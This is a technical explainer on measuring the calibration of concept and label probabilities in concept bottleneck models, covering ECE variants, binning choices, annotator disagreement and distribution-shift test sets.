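# Calibration of concept and label predictions in concept bottleneck models under distribution shift

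## Concept bottleneck models and calibrated probabilities

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a two-stage classifier. The first stage, the concept extractor, maps an input such as a photograph to a score for each concept in a fixed list of human-named concepts, such as "yellow crown", "red light" or "bone spur". The second stage, the inference layer, predicts a label from those scores alone. This design is attractive because a person can see which concepts the model detected and correct any that are wrong. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name, though classifiers built on human-named attributes go back at least to 2009. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80% of which are only about images.

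Both stages usually output numbers between 0 and 1, which readers tend to interpret as probabilities. These numbers are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are correct. For example, of all the concepts predicted at 80%, about 80% should be present.

### One bird, start to finish

The usual test bed is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as concepts. Their concept extractor is an image network that outputs one real number, called a logit, for each concept. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts each logit into a probability. Their inference layer is a single linear layer with a weight for each pair of species and concept, and the weighted sums become species probabilities.

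An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its correct value so that the label prediction updates. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a yellow warbler as an example. In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are only two concepts and two candidate species. The extractor gives "primary colour: yellow" a probability of 0.3, which is far too low, and "yellow crown" 0.4. The inference layer computes 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 − 2.5 = −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a 38% probability of yellow warbler. If a user sees that the bird is yellow and replaces the 0.3 with a 1, the sum rises to 2.3 and the probability to 91%.

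The predicted probability of a yellow crown stays at 0.4 throughout, although a yellow bird is fairly likely to have a yellow crown. A standard CBM treats the concepts as statistically independent given the image (the independence assumption), so correcting one does not change the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues model the correlations between concepts so that correcting one also updates those related to it. If such an update raised the probability of a yellow crown to 0.9, the predicted probability of the warbler would rise to 96%.

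In two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tried on CUB, the inference layer takes logits rather than probabilities, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. To intervene on a concept, they therefore set its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent.

### Soft and hard concept layers

The warbler sum used a soft concept layer, which passed 0.3 and 0.4 to the inference layer unchanged. A hard concept layer passes on only zeros and ones. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes two ways to get them. The first is thresholding the concept scores at 0.5. The second is treating the scores as probabilities, randomly drawing several sets of zeros and ones from them (five in that paper), and averaging the resulting label predictions.

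What passes between the stages affects calibration. With a cut at 0.5, both warbler concepts count as absent and the label probability falls from 38% to 8%. Averaging over all four combinations of the two concepts, each weighted by its probability, gives 40%. All three figures use the same concept probabilities and the same model weights. A real hard CBM would learn its own weights, which should narrow the gap, but a cut at 0.5 always erases the difference between a concept at 0.51 and one at 0.99.

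Hard CBMs convert each concept probability to 0 or 1 to reduce leakage, which is information about the label that passes through the concept layer without being part of the concepts' meaning. For example, a soft extractor could assign "black wing" 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another, and the inference layer could learn to tell the species apart from that difference. Binary values can carry much less of this extra information, but using them usually lowers label accuracy somewhat. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) measured 39.3% accuracy for a soft CBM and 38.0% for a hard one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

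### Training the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

- **Independent:** the extractor learns to predict the annotated concepts from images, and the inference layer separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the extractor learns first, and the inference layer then learns from the extractor's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter.

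On CUB, the joint model got 19.9% of species predictions wrong, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. A network of the same kind without concept training got 17.5% wrong. Concept error was about 3% under all three training schemes.

Each training scheme affects the probabilities differently. In an independent model, the inference layer is trained on zeros and ones but receives values like 0.7 in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this a train-test mismatch. The mismatch gives some reason to distrust the label probabilities even when the concept probabilities are good. Sequential training removes it.

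Joint training has a different problem, because the label loss also shapes the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) isolates this effect by training CBMs with a single concept and comparing them with an oracle that uses the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models predicted the label about as well as the oracle, but the joint model had learned useful information beyond the concept, which is leakage. The severity of leakage depends on λ. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) lowered λ on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and found that label accuracy stayed near perfect while agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. They found almost no such effect on CUB with full concept supervision, where combining the extractor from one joint model with the inference layer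 of another reduced accuracy by less than one point.

### Where the concepts come from

With human annotation, people mark which concepts each training example has, and the extractor learns from those labels (concept supervision). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability, which gives some reason to read the sigmoid outputs as probabilities. However, the labels don't always match the individual image. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the CUB labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, all crows are given that label. An extractor can therefore be counted as correct for predicting a black wing that the photograph does not show.

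Annotation is expensive, so many recent CBMs take concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which maps images and texts into a shared space. The concept score is the cosine similarity between an image and a text in that space, such as a photograph and the words "yellow crown". This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is not a probability.

Rescaling a similarity score to between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's similarities so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and treats the result as a kind of utility. This is a reasonable input for a classifier, but the training image with the highest similarity to "yellow crown" gets a 1 even if no bird in the set has a yellow crown.

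*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses concept activations that are even less like probabilities. A language model proposes the concepts, and a linear layer learns to produce activations that rise and fall with CLIP's image-concept similarities across the training images. The training loss rescales both the activations and the similarities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing them. Doubling every activation, or adding ten to all of them, would therefore leave the loss unchanged, so an activation of 1.7 means only "high for this dataset".

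The raw scores may not even track the concepts. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a concept. On CUB, the average CLIP scores were almost identical, and the paper reports failure rates of 40–50%, where a failure means that the image without the concept scored higher.

Other systems use a vision-language model to annotate images and train an ordinary extractor on those annotations. The extractor's sigmoid output is then a probability again, though strictly it is the probability that the vision-language model would label the concept as present. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate approach in which experts annotate a few hundred images and a statistical model fitted to those annotations converts positions in CLIP's embedding space into concept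 probabilities.

**Latent concepts.** Neuro-symbolic predictors have no concept annotations at all. They learn from labels plus fixed rules that connect concepts to labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving example in which the rule is "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian". For one dashcam image the extractor puts "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2. In the probabilistic family of these systems, the label probability is a sum over every combination of concepts c that the rule allows:

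P(label | image) = Σ P(label | c) × P(c | image)

Driving on is permitted only when there is no red light and no pedestrian. If the concepts are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so P(stop) = 0.92. The concept and label outputs both have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the training ties the output named "red light" to actual red lights. A model can still produce the right training labels from a wrong assignment of concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

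Some neuro-symbolic systems replace probability with fuzzy logic, which assigns statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. These degrees don't always behave like probabilities. For example, if "red light" has a value of 0.9, one common fuzzy rule for "or" gives "red light or red light" a value of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, whereas its probability would still be 0.9.

| Source of concepts | What the extractor puts out | Does calibration apply? |
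|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Probability for each concept | Yes |
| CLIP similarity, raw or rescaled | Similarity score | Only after conversion |
| Layer trained to match CLIP | Activation on an arbitrary scale | Only after conversion |
| Extractor trained on a vision-language model's answers | Probability of the model's answer | Yes, with human labels as the test |
| Labels plus rules | Probability for each latent concept | Yes, if the test data have concept labels |

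Converting concept scores to probabilities means fitting a function from scores to observed frequencies on examples whose true concepts are known. This step is easy to skip because calibration error can be computed for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, even if they aren't probabilities. A published calibration figure for a CLIP-based CBM depends on the conversion as much as on the model, so judging the figure requires knowing how the scores were converted. This problem rarely arises at the label stage, because most inference layers output label probabilities even when their inputs are raw concept scores. Fuzzy-logic systems are the main exception. Knab and colleagues add that a value between 0 and 1 may represent how strongly a concept is present. For example, a brightness of 0.6 can mean that a room is fairly bright, rather than that there is a 60% chance it is bright.

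### Calibration, overconfidence and accuracy

Write C = 1 when a concept is present. The extractor is calibrated for that concept if, for every value p that it puts out,

P(C = 1 | predicted p) = p

A model's concept predictions are calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive probability p, the concept is present in a fraction p. The same definition applies to label predictions, except that p is the fraction of inputs for which the label is correct.

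*V-ECE* (2026) defines a model as overconfident on yes-or-no predictions when the answer it favours is less likely to be true than it predicts. For example, an extractor is overconfident if it gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 in 100 images and only 70 of them contain one. It is also overconfident if it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.05 and pedestrians appear in 15% of those images, which is the worse mistake in driving. A model is underconfident when the answer it favours is more likely to be true than it predicts.

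Accuracy measures only how often the favoured answer is right, and a model can be accurate without being calibrated, or the reverse. About 20% of the concept entries in CUB are positive, according to Debole and colleagues. An extractor that outputs 0.2 for every concept in every photograph would be calibrated over the whole pool and 80% accurate, but useless. An extractor that always outputs 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 95% of the time is very accurate but overconfident. Accuracy and calibration also differ in trained models, though less sharply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Park's CBM with correlated concepts had a concept accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 85.4% for a soft CBM, while the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 5.0.

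### Inputs unlike the training data

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Koh and colleagues built a simple OOD test for one kind of shift by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reshuffling the backgrounds for the test. For example, robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

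Calibration depends on the input population as well as the model, because it compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies in that population. Suppose an extractor has learned to assign "black wing" a probability of 0.8 whenever it detects forest, and 80% of the forest birds in training had black wings. If only 40% of forest birds have black wings at deployment, 0.8 is far too high, even though the extractor has not changed.

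A user who reads the concepts as the reason for a decision relies on both sets of probabilities. The label probability helps the user decide whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The concept probabilities help the user judge how far to believe the explanation, which is why Debole and colleagues want calibrated concepts. The user can also use the concept probabilities to choose which concepts to check. With 112 concepts and little time, it is sensible to check the uncertain ones first, a policy that Vandenhirtz and colleagues test, but the user would then never check a wrong concept predicted at 0.98.

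Good label probabilities do not guarantee good concept probabilities. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that a CBM can be well calibrated on labels while its explanations are unreliable. In the driving example, a model that assigns "red light" a probability of 0.9 when the camera shows a pedestrian still stops correctly, so checking the labels will not reveal the error. Marconato and colleagues then change the rule so that in an emergency the car may proceed if there is no pedestrian, and the same concept error now sends the car forward despite the pedestrian.

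## Computing calibration error for concepts and for labels

Calibration has to be measured separately for labels and concepts, because a model's label probabilities can be well calibrated even when its concept probabilities are not. The usual measure for both is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. Label ECE can be computed from ordinary test labels, but concept ECE also requires true concept annotations for the test set.

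### The basic calculation

A single image can't show whether a probability of 0.9 was right, because the red light is either there or not. ECE therefore groups images with similar predictions and compares averages. For one yes-or-no concept, the steps are:

1. Run the extractor on every test image. Record the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.
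2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, called bins, and assign each image to the bin that contains its p.
3. In each bin, calculate the mean prediction and the share of images that have the concept.
4. Multiply the absolute difference between these two numbers by the bin's share of all images, and add up the results.

With n images in total and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean y in bin b − mean p in bin b|

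Here is an invented example with 1,000 dashcam images and five bins of width 0.2, two of which are empty.

| Images | Mean prediction for "red light" | Share with a red light | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08, so the predictions are off by 8 percentage points on average. Some papers multiply by 100 and print 8.

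Bins are used only to estimate calibration error. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, define the error itself without them, as the average over inputs of |P(y = 1 | p) − p|.

### Label ECE

A bird photograph in CUB has one correct species out of 200, so the model outputs 200 probabilities. The most common approach uses only the highest one as p and sets y to 1 if the predicted species is correct. This top-label ECE helps a user judge how far to trust the model's answer, but it leaves out the other 199 probabilities.

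Class-wise ECE treats each species as a separate yes-or-no question, calculates an ECE for each, and averages the results. The average is hard to interpret when there are many classes. For any one image, the predicted probabilities add up to 1 and so do the outcomes, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most 2. With 200 species, the class-wise average therefore can't exceed 0.01, however bad the model is. *V-ECE* adds up the class errors instead of averaging them, which on CUB would give a figure 200 times as large.

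There is also some evidence that class-wise metrics rank models differently from other calibration metrics. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, evaluated 117,702 image networks and compared how seven calibration metrics ranked some of them. Most of the rankings largely agreed, but those from the class-wise metrics agreed less with the rest. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the ranking from one class-wise metric correlated negatively with the rankings from widely used metrics.

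Some tasks have several yes-or-no labels for each input. In BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam frames, the labels are four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right), and more than one can be safe. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) calculate an ECE for each action and report the mean.

### Combining many concepts

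A CBM for CUB has 112 concepts, so it has 112 concept ECEs, but papers usually report one number. The mean concept ECE is the average of the 112 values. The pooled concept ECE is a single ECE computed after sorting the predictions for all concepts into one set of bins.

The mean of the per-concept ECEs and the pooled ECE can differ a lot. Suppose the extractor gives concepts A and B a probability of 0.9 in every image, but A is present in 70% of the images and B in all of them. The separate ECEs are 0.20 and 0.10, so their mean is 0.15. When the predictions are pooled, 85% of them are correct, so the pooled ECE is only 0.05. It is lower because the overestimate for A and the underestimate for B partly cancel.

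If both calculations use the same bins and the same number of images for each concept, the pooled ECE never exceeds the mean of the per-concept ECEs, because pooling adds positive and negative gaps together before taking the absolute value, so they can cancel. A paper could therefore report an improvement by switching from the mean to the pooled ECE, without changing the model.

In BEARS, Marconato and colleagues use both methods. On tasks that involve adding two handwritten digits, they pool the predictions for the first and second digit, because the same network reads both. This seems reasonable, since "the digit is a 3" means the same thing in either position. On BDD-OIA, which has 21 different concepts, they average the calibration errors of the individual concepts.

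Their BDD-OIA results also include figures for three groups of concepts that are hard to reconcile with the average. Their proposed method has a mean concept ECE of 0.58, but the group figures are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02. The three groups together contain all 21 concepts, so if the group figures were also means, the overall mean would be about 0.09. Pooling within each group could explain the low values, but either way, the group figures don't seem comparable to the 0.58.

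For a concept bottleneck model, I would treat the calibration error of each concept as the primary result, because a user reads a probability for a specific concept, such as 0.9 for "red light".

The mean ECE across concepts is a fair summary, but it can hide a single badly calibrated concept. If 111 concepts have an ECE of 0.01 and "red beak" has 0.50, the mean is only 0.014. Listing the worst few concepts next to the mean makes such cases visible.

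Evaluators have another choice to make when concepts have more than two values. Shapes3D, a set of rendered 3D objects, has five concepts, such as colour and shape. An evaluator can apply the top-label method to each concept or split them into 42 yes-or-no entries, such as "the object is red". According to Debole and colleagues, only 14% of those entries are positive. Most of the negative entries are easy to predict (a red object is obviously not blue), and the many confident, correct negative predictions lower the ECE.

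### Probability of presence or confidence in the answer

For a yes-or-no concept, p can mean two things. Under the presence convention, p is the probability that the concept is present, and y records whether it is. Under the confidence convention, p is the probability of the model's predicted answer, and y records whether that answer is right. A prediction of 0.1 for "pedestrian" then becomes 0.9 confidence in "no pedestrian".

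Suppose the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1 in half of the images, and 30% of those contain one. It gives 0.9 in the other half, and all of those contain one. Under the presence convention, the gaps between predicted probability and actual frequency are 0.2 and 0.1, each for half of the images, so the ECE is 0.15. Under the confidence convention, every prediction has a confidence of 0.9. The predictions are right in 70% of the first half and 100% of the second, so overall accuracy is 85% and the ECE is 0.05.

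In this example, the extractor always underestimates the probability that a pedestrian is present. It is therefore overconfident when it predicts no pedestrian and underconfident when it predicts one. Under the confidence convention, these errors cancel as they do in pooling, which hides the underestimation. The same happens when a concept is more common in new data than in training, so the presence convention is safer for tests under distribution shift.

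Knowing whether a model is overconfident is still useful. *V-ECE* shows that the presence-based error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, as long as no prediction is exactly 0.5. In the pedestrian example, the "no" predictions contribute 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of overconfidence and the "yes" predictions contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of underconfidence, which add up to the full error of 0.15.

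The formulas in papers don't always show which convention applies. For example, the concept ECE in BEARS compares "accuracy" with predicted probability in each bin, and for a yes-or-no concept that wording fits both conventions.

### Why ECE needs company

If a concept is present in 5% of images, an extractor that outputs 0.05 for every image has an ECE of zero, although it doesn't distinguish images with the concept from images without it.

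The Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², can distinguish extractors that have the same ECE. The constant extractor scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. A second extractor outputs 0.8 for one image in twenty, where the concept is present 80% of the time, and about 0.01 for the rest, where it is present about 1% of the time. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is about 0.018.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a part that measures how much uncertainty remains once the prediction is known. In the red-light table, if all images in a row have the same prediction, the calibration part is 0.010 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.114, for a total of 0.124. Red lights appear in 18% of the table's images, so always predicting 0.18 would score 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, only slightly worse than the extractor.

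Comparing a Brier score with that of a constant prediction at the concept's true frequency matters because Brier scores depend heavily on how common a concept is. The constant prediction scores 0.0475 for a concept present in 5% of images and 0.25 for one present in half, so a score of 0.05 is slightly worse than the constant prediction for the first concept and much better for the second. Some papers sum the squared errors for "present" and "absent", which doubles every score.

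A ranking measure captures only how well an extractor tells images apart. The usual one is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. The constant extractor gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the better one gets 0.89. ROC-AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Debole and colleagues report ROC-AUC for concepts alongside a calibration metric.

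### Number of bins and number of images

Even a perfectly calibrated extractor has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If it assigns a concept a probability of 0.5 in each of 100 images, the share of those images that contain the concept will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of the difference in each bin, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

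More bins mean fewer images per bin and more noise. With M bins, n images and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated extractor is roughly 0.31 × √(M/n). For 1,000 images, that is about 0.03 with 10 bins and 0.10 with 100. Real extractors put most predictions near 0 or 1, where outcomes vary less, so the noise is usually lower, but it grows in the same way as bins are added.

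Tao and colleagues observed this growth with between 5 and 500 bins. It was strongest after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. ECE after scaling doubled at 100 bins and quintupled at 500, and the ranking of models at 500 bins was almost unrelated to the ranking at 100. This makes sense because scaling removes most of the real error, so much of what remains is noise. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting ECE for scaled models at several bin counts.

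Noise pushes every per-concept ECE upward, so averaging over concepts does not remove it. The CUB test set has about 5,800 images. With 15 bins and evenly spread predictions, a perfectly calibrated extractor would have an ECE of about 0.016 on each concept, so the mean would also be about 0.016. Pooling gives about 650,000 predictions and would reduce this to 0.0015 if they were independent, but predictions for concepts in the same photograph are not. Pooling therefore reduces the noise, but it also lets overestimates on some concepts cancel underestimates on others.

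An evaluator can estimate the noise by keeping the model's predictions, drawing artificial outcomes from them (so that a prediction of 0.3 comes true with probability 0.3), and calculating the ECE. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same images. A measured ECE within that range is no evidence of miscalibration.

Using very few bins causes the opposite problem. Suppose half of the images in a bin have predictions of 0.82 and a true frequency of 0.92, and the other half have predictions of 0.98 and a true frequency of 0.88. The average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error. For M bins and n images, Hanada and Futami bound the total error of the estimate by a term proportional to 1/M for this averaging and one proportional to √(M/n) for noise, assuming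 that miscalibration changes smoothly with the prediction. The bound is smallest when M is proportional to the cube root of n, for instance 10 bins for 1,000 images and 20 for 8,000. It then shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many images.

Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of images. Most concepts are absent from most images, so equal-width bins tend to put nearly all predictions in the lowest bin and leave the middle bins almost empty. Equal-count bins divide the low probabilities more finely, but one bin may need to span most of the probability range to include enough images.

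### Metrics that avoid bins

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, object that the choice of bins lets an analyst adjust the result, deliberately or not. Their alternative, the empirical cumulative calibration error (ECCE), has no settings. It sorts the images by prediction from lowest to highest and keeps a running total of the differences:

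C_k = (1/n) × Σ (y_j − p_j), summed over the k lowest predictions

If the extractor is calibrated, the total stays near zero. The total rises over ranges where the extractor predicts too low and falls where it predicts too high. ECCE-MAD is the total's largest distance from zero. ECCE-R is the difference between the total's highest and lowest points, including its starting value of zero, and it equals the largest net error over any continuous range of predictions.

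In the red-light example, the total rises to 0.04 over the first 800 images, falls to 0.02 over the next 100, and returns to 0 by the end. ECCE-MAD and ECCE-R are both about 0.04, half the ECE of 0.08. ECCE and ECE agree when all the errors have the same sign. An overconfident extractor predicts too low when probabilities are low and too high when they are high, and ECCE-R then reflects only the larger of the two errors. An ECCE of 0.04 in one paper therefore does not indicate better calibration than an ECE of 0.08 in another.

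ECCE is also noisy, but its noise is predictable. For a perfectly calibrated extractor and a large test set of n images, the expected ECCE-R is at most about 0.8/√n, or 0.025 for 1,000 images, so it goes to zero as the test set grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that binned ECE does not go to zero if the bins keep getting narrower and the number of images in each stays limited. With a fixed number of bins, the noise in ECE fades as the test set grows, but the blurring remains. Debole and colleagues chose ECCE-R for their concept predictions because it does not depend on bins.

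ECE1, the binned metric in Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' paper, weights each bin by its width instead of its number of images, which is easy to miss. In the red-light example, this gives (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20)/5 = 0.09 instead of 0.08. The difference can be much larger when nearly all images are in one bin.

*V-ECE* instead splits the test set into five parts, fits a function that corrects the model's predictions on four of them, and uses that function on the fifth only to decide whether each prediction p should go up or down. It records y − p for predictions that should go up and p − y for those that should go down, where y is the true value, and averages the results to estimate ECE. If a concept is predicted at 0.9 but is present 70% of the time, the function lowers the prediction, and the average of 0.9 − y is the correct 0.2. Choosing the wrong direction makes the estimate smaller, so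 on average the method never overstates the true error.

The paper compares 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, using artificial outcomes so that the true error is known. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. V-ECE's default version, which typically recovered 84% of the true error, was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-count bins. Equal-count bins are therefore a reasonable choice for yes-or-no concepts, if results on tabular data carry over to images. V-ECE had a clearer advantage for labels with many classes, where it was the most accurate of five estimators.

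### When annotators disagree

All of these metrics treat y as correct. For concepts, y is often doubtful because people disagree about details such as whether a wing is black or brown.

One way to handle annotator disagreement is to use a soft label, the share of annotators who marked the concept as present. If three of five annotators see a black wing, the soft label is 0.6. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) replaces the share of positive outcomes in each bin with the mean of the soft labels and leaves the rest of the ECE formula unchanged. An extractor that predicts 0.6 for every such image has a SMECE of zero. If the labels are instead set by majority vote, they all become 1, and the same extractor has an ECE of 0.4.

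Collecting more images does not close that gap. In Leznik's simulation, a model that outputs exactly the right probabilities has an ECE of 0.1151 against thresholded labels with either 500 or 10,000 examples. The same problem affects CUB's majority-vote labels.

Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfident models when the labels are individual yes-or-no outcomes drawn from the true probabilities, but this doesn't follow. ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, so in a large sample a model that correctly outputs 0.51 has a gap near zero, while one that outputs 0.99 has a gap of about 0.48. Leznik accepts that ECE tends to zero for the correct model in this case. The bias towards overconfident models arises when the labels are instead made by thresholding the true probabilities.

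SMECE still compares averages, so an extractor that predicts 0.5 for two images with soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a perfect score. Leznik mentions two metrics from language processing, DistCE and EntCE, that use the full distribution of annotators' answers for each example.

The other response is to assume that there is a correct answer and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. Suppose an annotator marks a concept in 80% of the images that have it and in 10% of those that don't. If the concept is present in 5% of images, the annotator marks it in 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5% of them. An extractor that correctly predicts 5% then appears to be off by 8.5 percentage points. Hanada and Futami point out that neither more images nor a majority vote removes this bias in general.

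Their correction replaces each annotation A with (A − a)/(b − a), where a is the annotator's false positive rate and b is the true positive rate. In this example, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but their average is exactly 5%, and the usual ECE formula works with them. One can estimate a and b from the annotations alone if there are three annotators per image, or two annotators and two groups of images that differ in how common the concept is.

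This requires the annotators to make their mistakes independently and at the same rate whatever the model predicts. The second condition is difficult to meet, since images that are hard for people are often hard for models too. CUB probably violates it because the majority vote makes label errors depend on the species, and the model's predictions also depend on the species.

The two responses can lead to opposite conclusions. Hanada and Futami used CLIP to classify small photographs as animals or vehicles, with three human answers per image. Recalibrating the model to match the average human answer reduced its ECE against those answers from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased its ECE against the reference labels. Their corrected method increased ECE against the human answers and reduced it against the reference labels. Evaluators therefore need to decide before measuring whether a concept has a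 correct answer, as "pedestrian" usually does and "brownish wing" may not.

### Probabilities estimated by sampling

A standard extractor outputs a probability for each concept directly, but models that capture dependence between concepts sometimes can't. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes an extractor that starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, using those already filled in to predict the rest. The marginal (overall) probability of "red light" is then a sum over all combinations of the other concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million complete combinations. The label probability requires a similar sum, which is intractable in general.

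The practical alternative is to sample by running the extractor many times on the same image. The probability of a red light is then the share of runs whose output contains one. Label probabilities come from applying the rules to each sampled combination of concepts and counting how often each label results.

Too few samples per image make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose the true model probability is 0.5 for every image and the concept is present in half of them, so calibration is perfect. With 10 samples per image, some images will get an estimate of 0.8 and others 0.2 by chance, although the concept is equally common in both groups. If each possible estimate has its own bin, the ECE is about 0.12 with 10 samples, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. This error looks exactly like overconfidence, and adding test images does not reduce it because it comes from the estimated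 probabilities.

For an ensemble of extractors, averaging the predictions and then computing ECE can give a different result from averaging the extractors' individual ECEs. Suppose one extractor always outputs 1 and another always outputs 0 for a concept that is present half of the time. Each has an ECE of 0.5, but their averaged prediction of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If users see the averaged prediction, its ECE is the relevant one.

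Marginal probabilities also leave out how concepts depend on each other. Van Krieken and colleagues give an example with two digits, each 0 or 1, where a model has learned only that the digits differ. It should assign a probability of 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0), so each digit has a 50% chance of being 1. A model that treats the digits as independent can give each digit the same 50% chance, but it then assigns a probability of 25% to (0, 0), which is impossible. Concept ECE calculated one digit at a time is the same for both models.

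### What to report

Two calibration figures are comparable only if the choices behind them match. A report should therefore state:

- where the concept labels came from, how annotators' disagreements were settled, and how any raw scores became probabilities
- the number of test images and the number of positive examples for each concept
- whether p is the probability of presence or the confidence in the favoured answer, and whether label ECE is top-label or class-wise
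- the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and how the formula weights them
- whether the concept figure is a mean or pooled, along with the values for the worst concepts
- the Brier score, the Brier score of a constant prediction at the concept's frequency, and ROC-AUC
- the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same images
- the number of samples per image, if the probabilities come from sampling

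In-distribution and OOD results are harder to compare because equal-count bins have different boundaries on each test set unless the evaluator fixes them in advance. The sets may also differ in size, which makes the ECE estimate noisier on the smaller one. In one of the digit tasks in BEARS, for example, the in-distribution test set has 420 examples and the OOD set has 1,080. With ten equal-count bins and both digits pooled, chance alone would add roughly 0.03 to the ECE of a calibrated model on the smaller set and 0.02 on the larger. These amounts are negligible next to the differences in that experiment, but they could obscure a difference between two well-calibrated models. Drawing random subsets of equal size from both sets removes the size imbalance.

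Error bars also need an explanation. The spread over several training runs shows how much the result varies between runs, but it leaves out the uncertainty from the finite test set, because every run uses the same test images. Resampling the test set captures that uncertainty, provided that it draws whole images with all of their concepts, since the concepts in one image are not independent observations.

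## Building a shifted test set with concept labels

Testing calibration under distribution shift requires images that differ from the training data in a known way, and the true concept labels for those images. Changing the images is usually easier than labeling their concepts. Many published tests reuse concept labels taken from a bird's species or from the unaltered photograph, and whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of shift.

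### The kinds of shift

Noise, blur, fog and occlusion make an image harder to read without changing the scene, so they test whether the extractor becomes less certain as the visual evidence weakens. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) applies seven such corruptions to images of birds, animals and cancer cells, but reports only label accuracy on the corrupted images.

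Changing the background tests whether the extractor infers a concept from its surroundings. Koh and colleagues do this in TravelingBirds by pasting birds onto different backgrounds. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou use plain colours instead. Each species has its own background colour, which appears with 80% probability in training and 30% in the shifted test.

A concept can also become more or less common while looking the same. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of training images and 30% of images at deployment. Their odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9, and the odds for each image rise by the same factor. If the correct probability for an image was 0.5, it is now 0.79. An extractor that still outputs 0.5 ranks the images as well as before but underestimates the probability of a pedestrian. An evaluator can easily build this test by resampling any test set that already has concept labels.

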